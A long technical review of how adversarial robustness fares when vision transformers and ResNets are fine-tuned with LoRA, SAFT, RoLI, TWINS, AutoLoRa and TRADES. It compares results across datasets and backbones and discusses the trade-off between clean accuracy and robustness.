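PiSSA won by 4.6 points at the low learning rate and lost by 4.3 at the high one, but the two methods were almost equal when each had its best rate. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate reduced the differences in peak accuracy among nine LoRA variants to one or two per cent. Of 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 used a single fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise concludes that fixed settings may have led researchers to underestimate plain LoRA. At a very low rate, a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics problems, but plain LoRA's best result was higher than most variants' best results.

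Neither study tested adversarial training, and Lee and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to vision transformers. The estimate from the first training step also has limits. It implies that updating a random 5% of the weights should start faster than LoRA, yet this ended 30 points lower under PGD-20 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Lv and colleagues also got good robustness from LoRA on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of only 0.1. A low learning rate is still the most likely reason for the collapse on TinyImageNet, but only a learning-rate sweep with Wang and colleagues' own code could confirm it.

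*ALLoRA* (Huang and Balestriero, 2024), one of the papers that Wang and colleagues cite for LoRA's robustness gap, also fits this explanation. It attributes LoRA's weakness in short training runs partly to the slow start caused by initializing *B* to zero. It proposes larger steps for weights that are still small, while keeping the update low-rank.

Full fine-tuning may have been undertrained too, since Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack result for fully fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10 is about seven points below those of Yuan and colleagues and Lv and colleagues. SAFT's 41.61% is also below what either group got from plain LoRA. SAFT therefore matched only an unusually weak full fine-tuning baseline, and it might fall behind a better-trained one.

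Wang and colleagues also tested DoRA, a LoRA variant that learns the size and direction of the weights separately. It reached 40.29% under AutoAttack, closing more than half the gap between LoRA and SAFT at the same rank. They take the remaining gap as evidence against low-rank updates, because DoRA still limits its change in direction to rank 32. But DoRA also rescales the frozen weights, which can make the total change full-rank, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

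A sparse update could also be close to low-rank. The gradient of a weight is the product of its input and the gradient at its output, summed over the patches. The highest scores may therefore cluster in the weights that connect a few unusually active inputs to a few sensitive outputs. If they do, SAFT mostly changes a small block of each matrix, so its update is close to low-rank. Computing the singular values of SAFT's learned changes would test this without further training.

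## Does the choice of pre-trained model matter?

Parameter-efficient adversarial training works better, and fails less often, when the backbone is already robust. A robust backbone is not always necessary, since LoRA came within three points of full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 when it started from an ordinary one. But on a dataset with only 57 training images per class, LoRA with an ordinary backbone ended with about 1% accuracy even on clean images, while a robust backbone gave 45% under attack. Much less is known about whether pre-training without labels matters, because the main LoRA and SAFT experiments almost certainly used backbones trained with labels.

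### Can a small update make an ordinary backbone robust?

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared a ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet pre-training to one pre-trained adversarially on ImageNet, with three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. They fine-tuned both adversarially in six ways, using PGD-7 and a budget of 8/255. Their LoRA corrections had rank 16 and covered only the query and value matrices, so they had about 0.6 million trained parameters, an eighth as many as in Yuan and colleagues' LoRA experiments.

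Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent. Caltech256 contains photographs in 257 categories.

| Trained part | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, ordinary backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 87.91 / 50.45 | 89.32 / 51.62 | 52.82 / 25.91 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 90.03 / 56.28 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 75.22 / 45.16 |
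| Adapters | 64.19 / 29.13 | 88.17 / 52.63 | 46.24 / 10.94 | 78.11 / 46.51 |
| Bias terms | 56.30 / 31.19 | 88.29 / 52.94 | 41.07 / 16.07 | 77.09 / 47.19 |
| Prompts | 68.61 / 31.40 | 88.64 / 54.25 | 36.94 / 9.89 | 75.54 / 46.79 |
| Linear layer | 52.99 / 0.21 | 84.42 / 35.81 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 79.35 / 48.22 |

The robust backbone improved results in every row of the table, with the largest gains for methods that update few parameters. Full fine-tuning was the most robust method on both datasets with the ordinary backbone, but LoRA beat it by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on Caltech256 with the robust one.

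A linear layer could not make the ordinary backbone robust at all. The attack changes the features before they reach that layer, and no choice of weights in the layer can undo a large enough change.

More pre-training data did not make up for the lack of adversarial pre-training. Starting from a CLIP image encoder, LoRA reached 41.01% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 4.86% on Caltech256. Even full fine-tuning reached only 5.29% on Caltech256.

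A small update can make a non-robust pre-trained model robust. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues started from ViT-B models with 0% robust accuracy, and their LoRA and SAFT updates raised it to between 39% and 47% under AutoAttack. Hua and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods either fail or become much less robust without a robust backbone, but that is too strong for LoRA on CIFAR-10, where their own result is close to full fine-tuning. These results do not explain why a small update failed on Caltech256.

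### Why did LoRA fail on Caltech256?

The number of training images per class is one plausible reason. The table below gives LoRA's robust accuracy under PGD as a share of full fine-tuning's in the same experiment. All backbones are ordinary ViT-B models.

| Dataset | Experiment by | Training images | Images per class | LoRA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hua and colleagues | 50,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
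| CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | 50,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| Imagenette | Yuan and colleagues | 13,000 | 1,300 | 90% |
| ImageNet | Yuan and colleagues | 1.3 million | 1,300 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yuan and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 84% |
| TinyImageNet | Yuan and colleagues | 100,000 | 500 | 84% |
| Caltech256 | Hua and colleagues | 14,649 | 57 | 4% |

LoRA's share falls steadily as the number of images per class falls. The total number of images predicts the share less well, since LoRA did well on Imagenette, which is smaller than Caltech256. High resolution is not the cause, because Imagenette and ImageNet photographs are as large as those in Caltech256. However, three of Yuan and colleagues' datasets consist of ImageNet classes that the backbone had already learned to recognise, which probably made those datasets easier.

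The drop from 84% to 4% is also too sudden to be just a continuation of the trend. Training only the bias terms gave 62% of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, so robust accuracy does not necessarily collapse when the update is small and images are scarce.

LoRA's clean accuracy on Caltech256 was 1.01%, barely above guessing, so the model had not learned the task at all. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on TinyImageNet, by contrast, LoRA learned the task but did not become robust. With CLIP as the backbone, LoRA's clean and robust accuracy on Caltech256 were both 4.86%. Identical figures suggest that the network gives every image the same answer, as Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks.

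The learning rate may have contributed. Hua and colleagues chose it by search, but the lowest base rate they tried for LoRA with a randomly initialised output layer was 0.001. That rate was the best for a robust Swin transformer on Caltech256, so a lower one might have been better. The rate may need to be chosen even more carefully for an ordinary backbone, because its features change greatly under attack at the start of training.

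Ngnawé and colleagues found similar collapses when fully fine-tuning ordinary backbones, and prevented them by raising the perturbation budget gradually. Hua and colleagues describe no such schedule. Trying one with LoRA on Caltech256 would show whether an ordinary backbone is inadequate there or whether the perturbation budget started too high.

Resolution may explain some of the differences between groups on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues enlarged the images to the size the backbone expects, and got 47.68% with very small LoRA corrections. Wang and colleagues kept them at 32 × 32 and used smaller patches. This seems to have badly hurt their Swin-B model, which had 87.26% clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 97.88% for Yuan and colleagues' Swin-B. A Swin transformer merges neighbouring patches three times, so an 8 × 8 grid shrinks to a single patch by the last stage, where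 attention then has no other patches to compare it with. With LoRA, Wang and colleagues' Swin-B reached 29.85% under AutoAttack and Yuan and colleagues' reached 43.08%. A poor fit between the images and the backbone can therefore reduce robustness more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning does.

### What does a robust backbone pass on?

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust backbone on either clean or adversarial images to separate inherited robustness from robustness learned during fine-tuning. Their Swin-B results are below, with clean accuracy first and PGD-10 accuracy second.

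| Trained part | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Caltech256, clean training | Caltech256, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 98.66 / 0.92 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 87.89 / 0.16 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| LoRA | 98.49 / 13.51 | 90.02 / 56.88 | 87.24 / 1.49 | 77.02 / 50.25 |
| Linear layer | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

When a robust model was adapted on clean Caltech256 images, training a linear layer gave 47.10% robust accuracy, but LoRA gave 1.49%, even though it left every pre-trained weight frozen. Low-rank corrections trained on clean images can evidently cancel almost all of a backbone's robustness, so a developer who adapts a robust model with ordinary LoRA should not expect it to stay robust.

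Hua and colleagues attribute 99% of the fully fine-tuned model's robustness on Caltech256 to adversarial fine-tuning, because clean fine-tuning left almost none. This understates the backbone's contribution, since the same adversarial fine-tuning reached only 34.77% robustness from an ordinary Swin-B, 14 points less than from the robust backbone. A robust backbone can thus help adversarial fine-tuning even when clean fine-tuning would remove almost all of its robustness.

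Linear probing did best on Caltech256 but worst on CIFAR-10, where the frozen features fit the new classes less well. Hua and colleagues propose a way to predict this. They measure how far an ordinary linear probe falls short of ordinary full fine-tuning:

$$\frac{\text{acc}(\text{linear}) - \text{acc}(\text{full})}{\text{acc}(\text{full})}$$

They then calculate the same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial training. With the Swin-B figures above, the clean ratio is −8% on CIFAR-10 and −3% on Caltech256, and the robust ratio is −37% on CIFAR-10 and +11% on Caltech256. Across 51 models, the two ratios have a correlation of 0.90, so a developer could use a quick test on clean images to decide whether to try adversarial linear probing. The correlation is less certain than it looks, though, because the models cover only five datasets and each one appears in several of the pairs compared.

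### Starting from a robust output layer

A new output layer normally starts with random weights, so the first updates it sends back into the backbone are partly noise. Hua and colleagues' method, robust linear initialization (RoLI), avoids this in two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train only the linear layer on adversarial examples.
2. Keep that layer as the starting point, then adversarially fine-tune all the weights or a small update.

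The results below are for the robust Swin-B under PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. Birds and Dogs are datasets of 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds.

| Trained part | Output layer starts from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer only | Random weights | 37.30 | 25.46 | 54.47 | 24.56 | 45.45 |
| All weights | Random weights | 59.12 | 35.62 | 49.13 | 31.55 | 24.79 |
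| All weights | RoLI | 60.85 | 37.38 | 55.42 | 32.03 | 45.57 |
| LoRA | Random weights | 56.88 | 34.83 | 50.25 | 29.65 | 39.24 |
| LoRA | RoLI | 58.62 | 35.18 | 54.50 | 26.77 | 46.76 |

RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, averaged over the datasets and four fine-tuning methods. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from full fine-tuning, which improved by 6.2 points. The three parameter-efficient methods (LoRA, adapters and bias terms) improved by 1.2 points on average, but all three became less robust on the bird images.

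The largest gains came where linear probing alone was already strong. On Caltech256, LoRA with RoLI was only 0.03 points more robust than the linear layer alone, and its clean accuracy was identical. On such datasets, RoLI helps mainly by stopping fine-tuning from destroying a good solution. The Dogs result also makes the backbone look better than it is, because that dataset consists of ImageNet photographs.

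The paper's supplement says that RoLI sets both LoRA matrices to zero at the start of the second stage. This would keep both gradients at zero, so LoRA could not learn. But LoRA did learn on CIFAR-10, where it was 21 points more robust than the linear layer, so the experiments presumably used different starting values.

Inherited robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in pre-training. The backbone was pre-trained at 4/255. At that budget, the adversarially trained linear layer had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on the dog images, ten points more than LoRA with a random output layer. At 8/255 it had 30.9%, 1.5 points less than LoRA with a random output layer. LoRA with RoLI was more accurate than both, with 74.3% at 4/255 and 38.4% at 8/255.

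RoLI takes longer because it trains adversarially twice. Training the first layer on clean images is quicker, and with LoRA it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on Caltech256.

### Keeping the backbone's old statistics

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to keep a robust backbone robust during fine-tuning through its batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers use the current batch's mean and standard deviation and keep running averages of both for use afterwards. In ordinary fine-tuning, the new task's statistics gradually replace those from pre-training.

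TWINS keeps both sets by running two versions of the network with shared weights. The adaptive version normalises with statistics from the current batch, and the frozen version always uses those from adversarial pre-training. PGD attacks the adaptive version, and each version then receives half of the attacked images. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{adaptive}} + \lambda L_{\text{frozen}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the frozen version. The shared weights therefore have to work with the old statistics as well as the new ones. After training, only the adaptive version remains, so the final network is no larger or slower.

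Liu and colleagues tested TWINS on a ResNet-50 adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Adversarial fine-tuning | With TWINS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 / 48.46 | 91.24 / 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 / 23.47 | 70.72 / 26.73 |
| Caltech256 | 75.90 / 43.85 | 76.86 / 43.69 |
| Birds | 65.74 / 22.82 | 68.09 / 22.33 |
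| Dogs | 60.09 / 12.30 | 64.98 / 14.37 |

TWINS improved clean accuracy on all five datasets and robust accuracy on three. The average gain in robust accuracy was 1.2 points. It also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 2.9 points without TWINS.

Part of the gain comes from holding the batch normalisation statistics fixed, not from inherited robustness. In a network with ordinary batch normalisation, shrinking a weight vector leaves the layer's output unchanged but makes the gradient larger. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so training steps can grow larger and noisier without improving in direction. Fixing the statistics removes this effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pre-training statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, results got worse, so the pre-training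 statistics carry useful information. On some datasets the results still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, so fixing the statistics also helps by itself.

TWINS trains all the weights, so it is not parameter-efficient. It also doesn't transfer directly to vision transformers, because their layer norms store no statistics for it to preserve. Liu and colleagues suggest extending TWINS to layer norms because the argument about gradients still applies, but the extension would keep only that half of the method's rationale.

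Their comparison of backbones supports Hua and colleagues' main point even for full fine-tuning. On Caltech256, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 31.78% from random weights, 39.86% from an ordinary backbone and 48.37% from a robust one. On the bird images, it was 3.73%, 19.68% and 26.60%. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from adversarial pre-training on CIFAR-10, but they pre-trained and fine-tuned on the same images. A robust backbone seems to matter more when its robustness was learned from a larger dataset and the new task has few images.

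### Does it matter that the backbone is self-supervised?

Self-supervised backbones are sometimes slightly more robust than supervised ones before adversarial training, but the advantage depends on the attack and how the backbone is adapted. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models with a supervised one, all pre-trained on ImageNet.

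The first two columns of results show averages over many attacks, with a frozen backbone and a linear layer. The last two use FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Pre-training | ImageNet | Other datasets | CIFAR-10, linear layer | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 / 40.5 | 80.5 / 40.3 | 94.7 / 33.0 | 96.9 / 72.0 |
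| BYOL | 74.6 / 38.9 | 78.7 / 36.6 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 96.9 / 67.0 |
| VICReg | 71.3 / 37.0 | 79.9 / 37.7 | 92.8 / 33.0 | 97.1 / 68.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 / 36.5 | 80.3 / 37.8 | 92.3 / 33.0 | 97.1 / 66.9 |
| DINO | 75.3 / 34.2 | 80.7 / 35.6 | 93.9 / 27.6 | 96.9 / 77.8 |
| SwAV | 75.3 / 32.6 | 79.2 / 32.4 | 93.9 / 19.4 | 96.8 / 79.9 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 / 32.1 | 73.1 / 33.0 | 91.0 / 37.9 | 97.2 / 67.3 |
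| Supervised | 76.1 / 34.5 | 74.6 / 31.2 | 91.4 / 42.8 | 96.2 / 62.3 |

Çağatan and colleagues describe the self-supervised models as consistently more robust on ImageNet, but in their figures DINO, SwAV and SimCLR had lower accuracy under attack than the supervised model. On the other datasets, all seven self-supervised models beat it by 1 to 9 points.

Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably and changed which models were most robust. For attacks designed separately for each image, the rank correlation between the models' losses on ImageNet and on the new datasets was 0.79 with a linear layer but only 0.12 after full fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, the correlation stayed high (0.83 and 0.88). Under FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, the supervised model was the most robust and SwAV the least with a linear layer, but full fine-tuning reversed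 their positions.

Architecture also matters. DINO lost 55% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack with a ResNet-50 and 42% with a ViT-B, whereas MoCo v3 lost 46% with the ResNet-50 and 51% with the ViT-B. A result for one self-supervised method on one network is therefore weak evidence about self-supervised models in general.

None of these models had adversarial training, and the attacks were weak. The listed budgets for the main gradient attacks are 0.25 and 1, presumably out of 255, while the usual budget is 8. At 8/255, the ordinary backbones that Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A small advantage in robustness at a tiny budget may make no difference once adversarial fine-tuning begins.

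The LoRA and SAFT results don't directly test whether small updates work on MAE or DINO. Both groups say their backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard labelled version of ImageNet, and neither mentions a self-supervised method. The usual public weights for these networks were trained with labels, so theirs almost certainly were too.

Results may differ between pre-trained models. MAE's features work much worse with a linear layer than after fine-tuning, so MAE may be a poor match for RoLI, whose first stage relies on a linear layer. Contrastive features separate classes better before fine-tuning. The lack of labels in pre-training may matter less if the pre-training was adversarial, since DynACL++ matched supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a frozen backbone.

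LoFT applies LoRA to a self-supervised model but is compared mainly with an earlier self-supervised method, so it doesn't show how a supervised backbone would have performed. A direct test would pre-train the same ViT-B architecture on the same images using supervised learning, MAE, DINO and MoCo v3, then adversarially train the same LoRA corrections on each backbone with a separately tuned learning rate. Including Caltech256 would be especially useful because CIFAR-10 has enough images per class to hide much of the difference between backbones.

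## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks have only about one percentage point less clean accuracy than an ordinary network. Backbones that become robust during fine-tuning usually lose much more. When Wang and colleagues ran full adversarial fine-tuning on ViT-B, clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100. Training fewer weights makes the drop smaller in some experiments and larger in others, and the choice of training loss often matters more than the number of weights trained.

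### Why the two goals can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, demonstrate the conflict with an artificial task. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other *d* features are mostly noise, with a slight lean towards the label:

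$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1), \qquad i = 2, \dots, d+1$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1. With *d* = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single one has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03*y*. That mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

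Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the average gives the wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The same attack can only reduce a strong feature of 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of the average.

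Combining both kinds of feature doesn't remove the conflict. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are usually right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these exceptions right, which means following the weak features when the two disagree. An attack on a typical input creates the same disagreement, except that now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it gets at most a fifth of these attacked inputs right. They make up 95% of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. The general bound is

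$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

where *p* is the accuracy of the strong feature. With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training method determines which features a simple linear classifier uses. When the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

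### Does the conflict apply to real images?

The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so it doesn't prove that robust image classifiers must be less accurate. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and lose almost no accuracy. Nobody knows how accurate a classifier could be if it used all the robust features of a photograph.

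Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks may get some of their benchmark accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part if they became robust. This is their answer to the common view, which they acknowledge, that human vision shows classification can be both accurate and robust. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets.

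Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that current training methods cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could move both images towards each other by the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and they would still not meet.

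They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2*r* apart and an attack can move an image by at most *r*. The classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. This works because an attacked image is still within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap between classes, because any combination of feature values can occur with either label.

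However, building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, and a network learns from only 50,000 examples. The distance test is also easy to pass, since two CIFAR-10 images count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs enough. The proof makes it unlikely that accuracy and robustness must conflict on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how to train a network that achieves both.

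Yang and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy lost in practice to poor generalization, because robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images. They narrowed this gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy by combining the TRADES method with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

### How far more data narrows the gap

Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, suggest that better training can recover much of the lost accuracy. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from April 2026, with accuracy in per cent and a budget of about 8/255. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of convolutional networks, and DKL is one of the losses that Lv and colleagues used in HyperAT.

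| Model | Synthetic training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WRN-28-10 | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| DKL, WRN-34-10 | None | 85.31 | 57.09 |
| DKL, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| Top entry, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two DKL entries come from the same paper. The one trained with synthetic images is 6.9 points more accurate on clean images and 10.6 points more robust, so more data can improve both. The top entry used a much larger network and 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has training images.

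Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's, but this gap probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network robust. The ordinary network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images, and Wang and colleagues' ViT-B reached 96.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another entry combines a robust network with a second network and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Running more than one network can therefore also recover some clean accuracy, but every prediction then takes more computation.

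The leaderboard uses other attacks as well as AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the project, invites researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences. One such attack lowered the robust accuracy of an entry called MeanSparse from 75.28% to 73.10%, moving it from first place to second.

The cost seems to be higher on harder tasks. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, even after training with 50 million synthetic images. Wang and colleagues' ViT-B had 86.10% clean accuracy on the same dataset after ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison is rough because the models differ in architecture and pre-training. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA and SAFT without synthetic images, so their results don't show how much extra data would help a small update.

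### Choosing a balance with TRADES

TRADES is an adversarial training method that lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. For an image *x*, its attacked version *x̃* and its label *y*, the loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(h(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where *h* gives the model's predicted probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second, weighted by β, penalises changes in the prediction under attack, as in the loss that Dong and colleagues used on film reviews. Ordinary PGD training has no separate term for clean images.

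With β = 0, TRADES is just ordinary training. As β grows, stable predictions matter more than confident ones. Suppose a task has two classes and training could produce one of three models, which assign different probabilities to the correct class. Their losses would be:

| Probability on clean / attacked image | β = 0.05 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
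| 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The first model has the lowest loss at β = 0.05, the second at β = 0.3 and the third at β = 1. Each increase in β favours a model that is less confident on the clean image but whose predictions change less under attack. All three classify this clean image correctly, but on a harder image the drop in confidence could change the predicted class. A very large β would favour a model that gives every image the same probabilities, because no attack could change its predictions.

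### AutoLoRa: separating the clean and adversarial tasks

*AutoLoRa* (ICLR 2024) addresses a problem with training one backbone on both terms of this loss, which is that the two terms' gradients with respect to the backbone's weights can partly oppose each other. On a dataset of textures, the cosine similarity between these gradients stayed roughly between −0.55 and −0.3 during training, both with TRADES and with TWINS, the method that preserves a robust backbone's old normalisation statistics.

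A negative similarity means that a small gradient step for one objective makes the other worse. If the two gradients have equal length and a similarity of −0.5, a step along their sum improves each objective half as fast as a step for that objective alone. The researchers argue that this conflict makes training unstable and sensitive to its settings.

However, negative similarity between the gradients doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong. At a minimum of the combined loss, the average gradients of its two weighted terms must cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. TWINS had a less negative similarity than TRADES and was slightly more robust, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

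Their solution sends clean and attacked images through different weights. Attacked images go through the backbone, while clean images go through the backbone plus a LoRA correction *BA*. The loss is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_{\bar\theta+BA}(x), y\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_{\theta}(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\,\|\,h_{\theta}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

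The bar over θ means the backbone's weights are used in the calculation but receive no gradient from it. The first term trains the LoRA branch to classify clean images, and the second trains the backbone to classify attacked ones. The third pulls the backbone's predictions on attacked images towards the branch's predictions on the clean originals, so the branch acts as a teacher. The two paths share an output layer, so the objectives can still conflict there.

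AutoLoRa sets the weights from the branch's accuracy *s* on clean training images, with $\lambda_1 = 1 - s$ and $\lambda_2 = 6s$ by default. As accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, $\lambda_1$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ rises from 2.4 to 5.4. Training therefore starts mostly with the clean task and moves towards the adversarial one. The method also halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

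AutoLoRa updates the whole backbone, so it is not parameter-efficient in the usual sense. Each new task needs a full copy of the network, and the LoRA branch doesn't limit how far the backbone can move from its pre-trained weights. At rank 8, this branch adds almost 5% to the number of trained weights, and AutoLoRa discards it after training.

The researchers compared the methods on a ResNet-50 adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table also includes the TWINS results that Liu and colleagues originally published for the same kind of backbone.

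| Dataset | TRADES | TWINS, re-run | TWINS, original | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 91.24 / 49.81 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 70.72 / 26.73 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| Caltech256 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 76.86 / 43.69 | 69.85 / 42.63 |
| Birds | 57.27 / 23.09 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 68.09 / 22.33 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
| Dogs | 62.68 / 12.73 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 64.98 / 14.37 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
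| Textures | 52.99 / 23.35 | 54.22 / 23.88 | – | 53.35 / 25.59 |

AutoLoRa was more robust than the re-run TWINS on all six datasets, by 1.2 points on average. Its clean accuracy was higher on three and lower on the other three. With the smaller ResNet-18, it was also 1.2 points more robust on average, but its clean accuracy was lower on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Compared with TRADES, AutoLoRa improved both measures on five of the six datasets in the table. The exception was Dogs, where its clean accuracy was 0.35 points lower. The paper lists a gain of 0.15 there, which doesn't match its own figures.

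AutoLoRa's lead is less clear against the original TWINS results. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 to 7.0 points lower, and it is more robust on four datasets but less robust on Caltech256. The re-run combined TWINS with the TRADES loss, while Liu and colleagues' original figures probably come from ordinary adversarial training. This may explain why the re-run had lower clean accuracy but higher robustness. Much of the difference between AutoLoRa and the original TWINS may therefore come from how each method balances clean accuracy against robustness.

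### Do small updates raise or lower clean accuracy?

Results are mixed on whether parameter-efficient fine-tuning helps clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues found that FullLoRA had higher clean accuracy than full adversarial fine-tuning on all five of their datasets, by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on the others. Wang and colleagues found that, with ordinary PGD training, SAFT had clean accuracy 1.5 to 5.0 points lower than full fine-tuning in all five of their comparisons.

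Wang and colleagues suggest that frozen weights leave the network less freedom to fit clean images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because FullLoRA also freezes nearly all the original weights. FullLoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning on every dataset, so it may have gained clean accuracy partly by giving up robustness. Differences in learning rate probably contribute too.

Changing the loss helps separate these effects. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 separately using PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART. MART gives more weight to misclassified images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

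| Loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| TRADES | 86.24 / 41.38 | 86.26 / 38.00 | 87.00 / 41.04 |
| MART | 75.91 / 44.73 | 66.66 / 38.00 | 70.68 / 40.50 |

With TRADES, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly identical clean accuracy, but LoRA was 3.4 points less robust. This is a fairer measure of LoRA's disadvantage than the PGD results, where clean accuracy and robustness both differ. SAFT did about as well as full fine-tuning, with clean accuracy 0.8 points higher and robustness 0.3 points lower.

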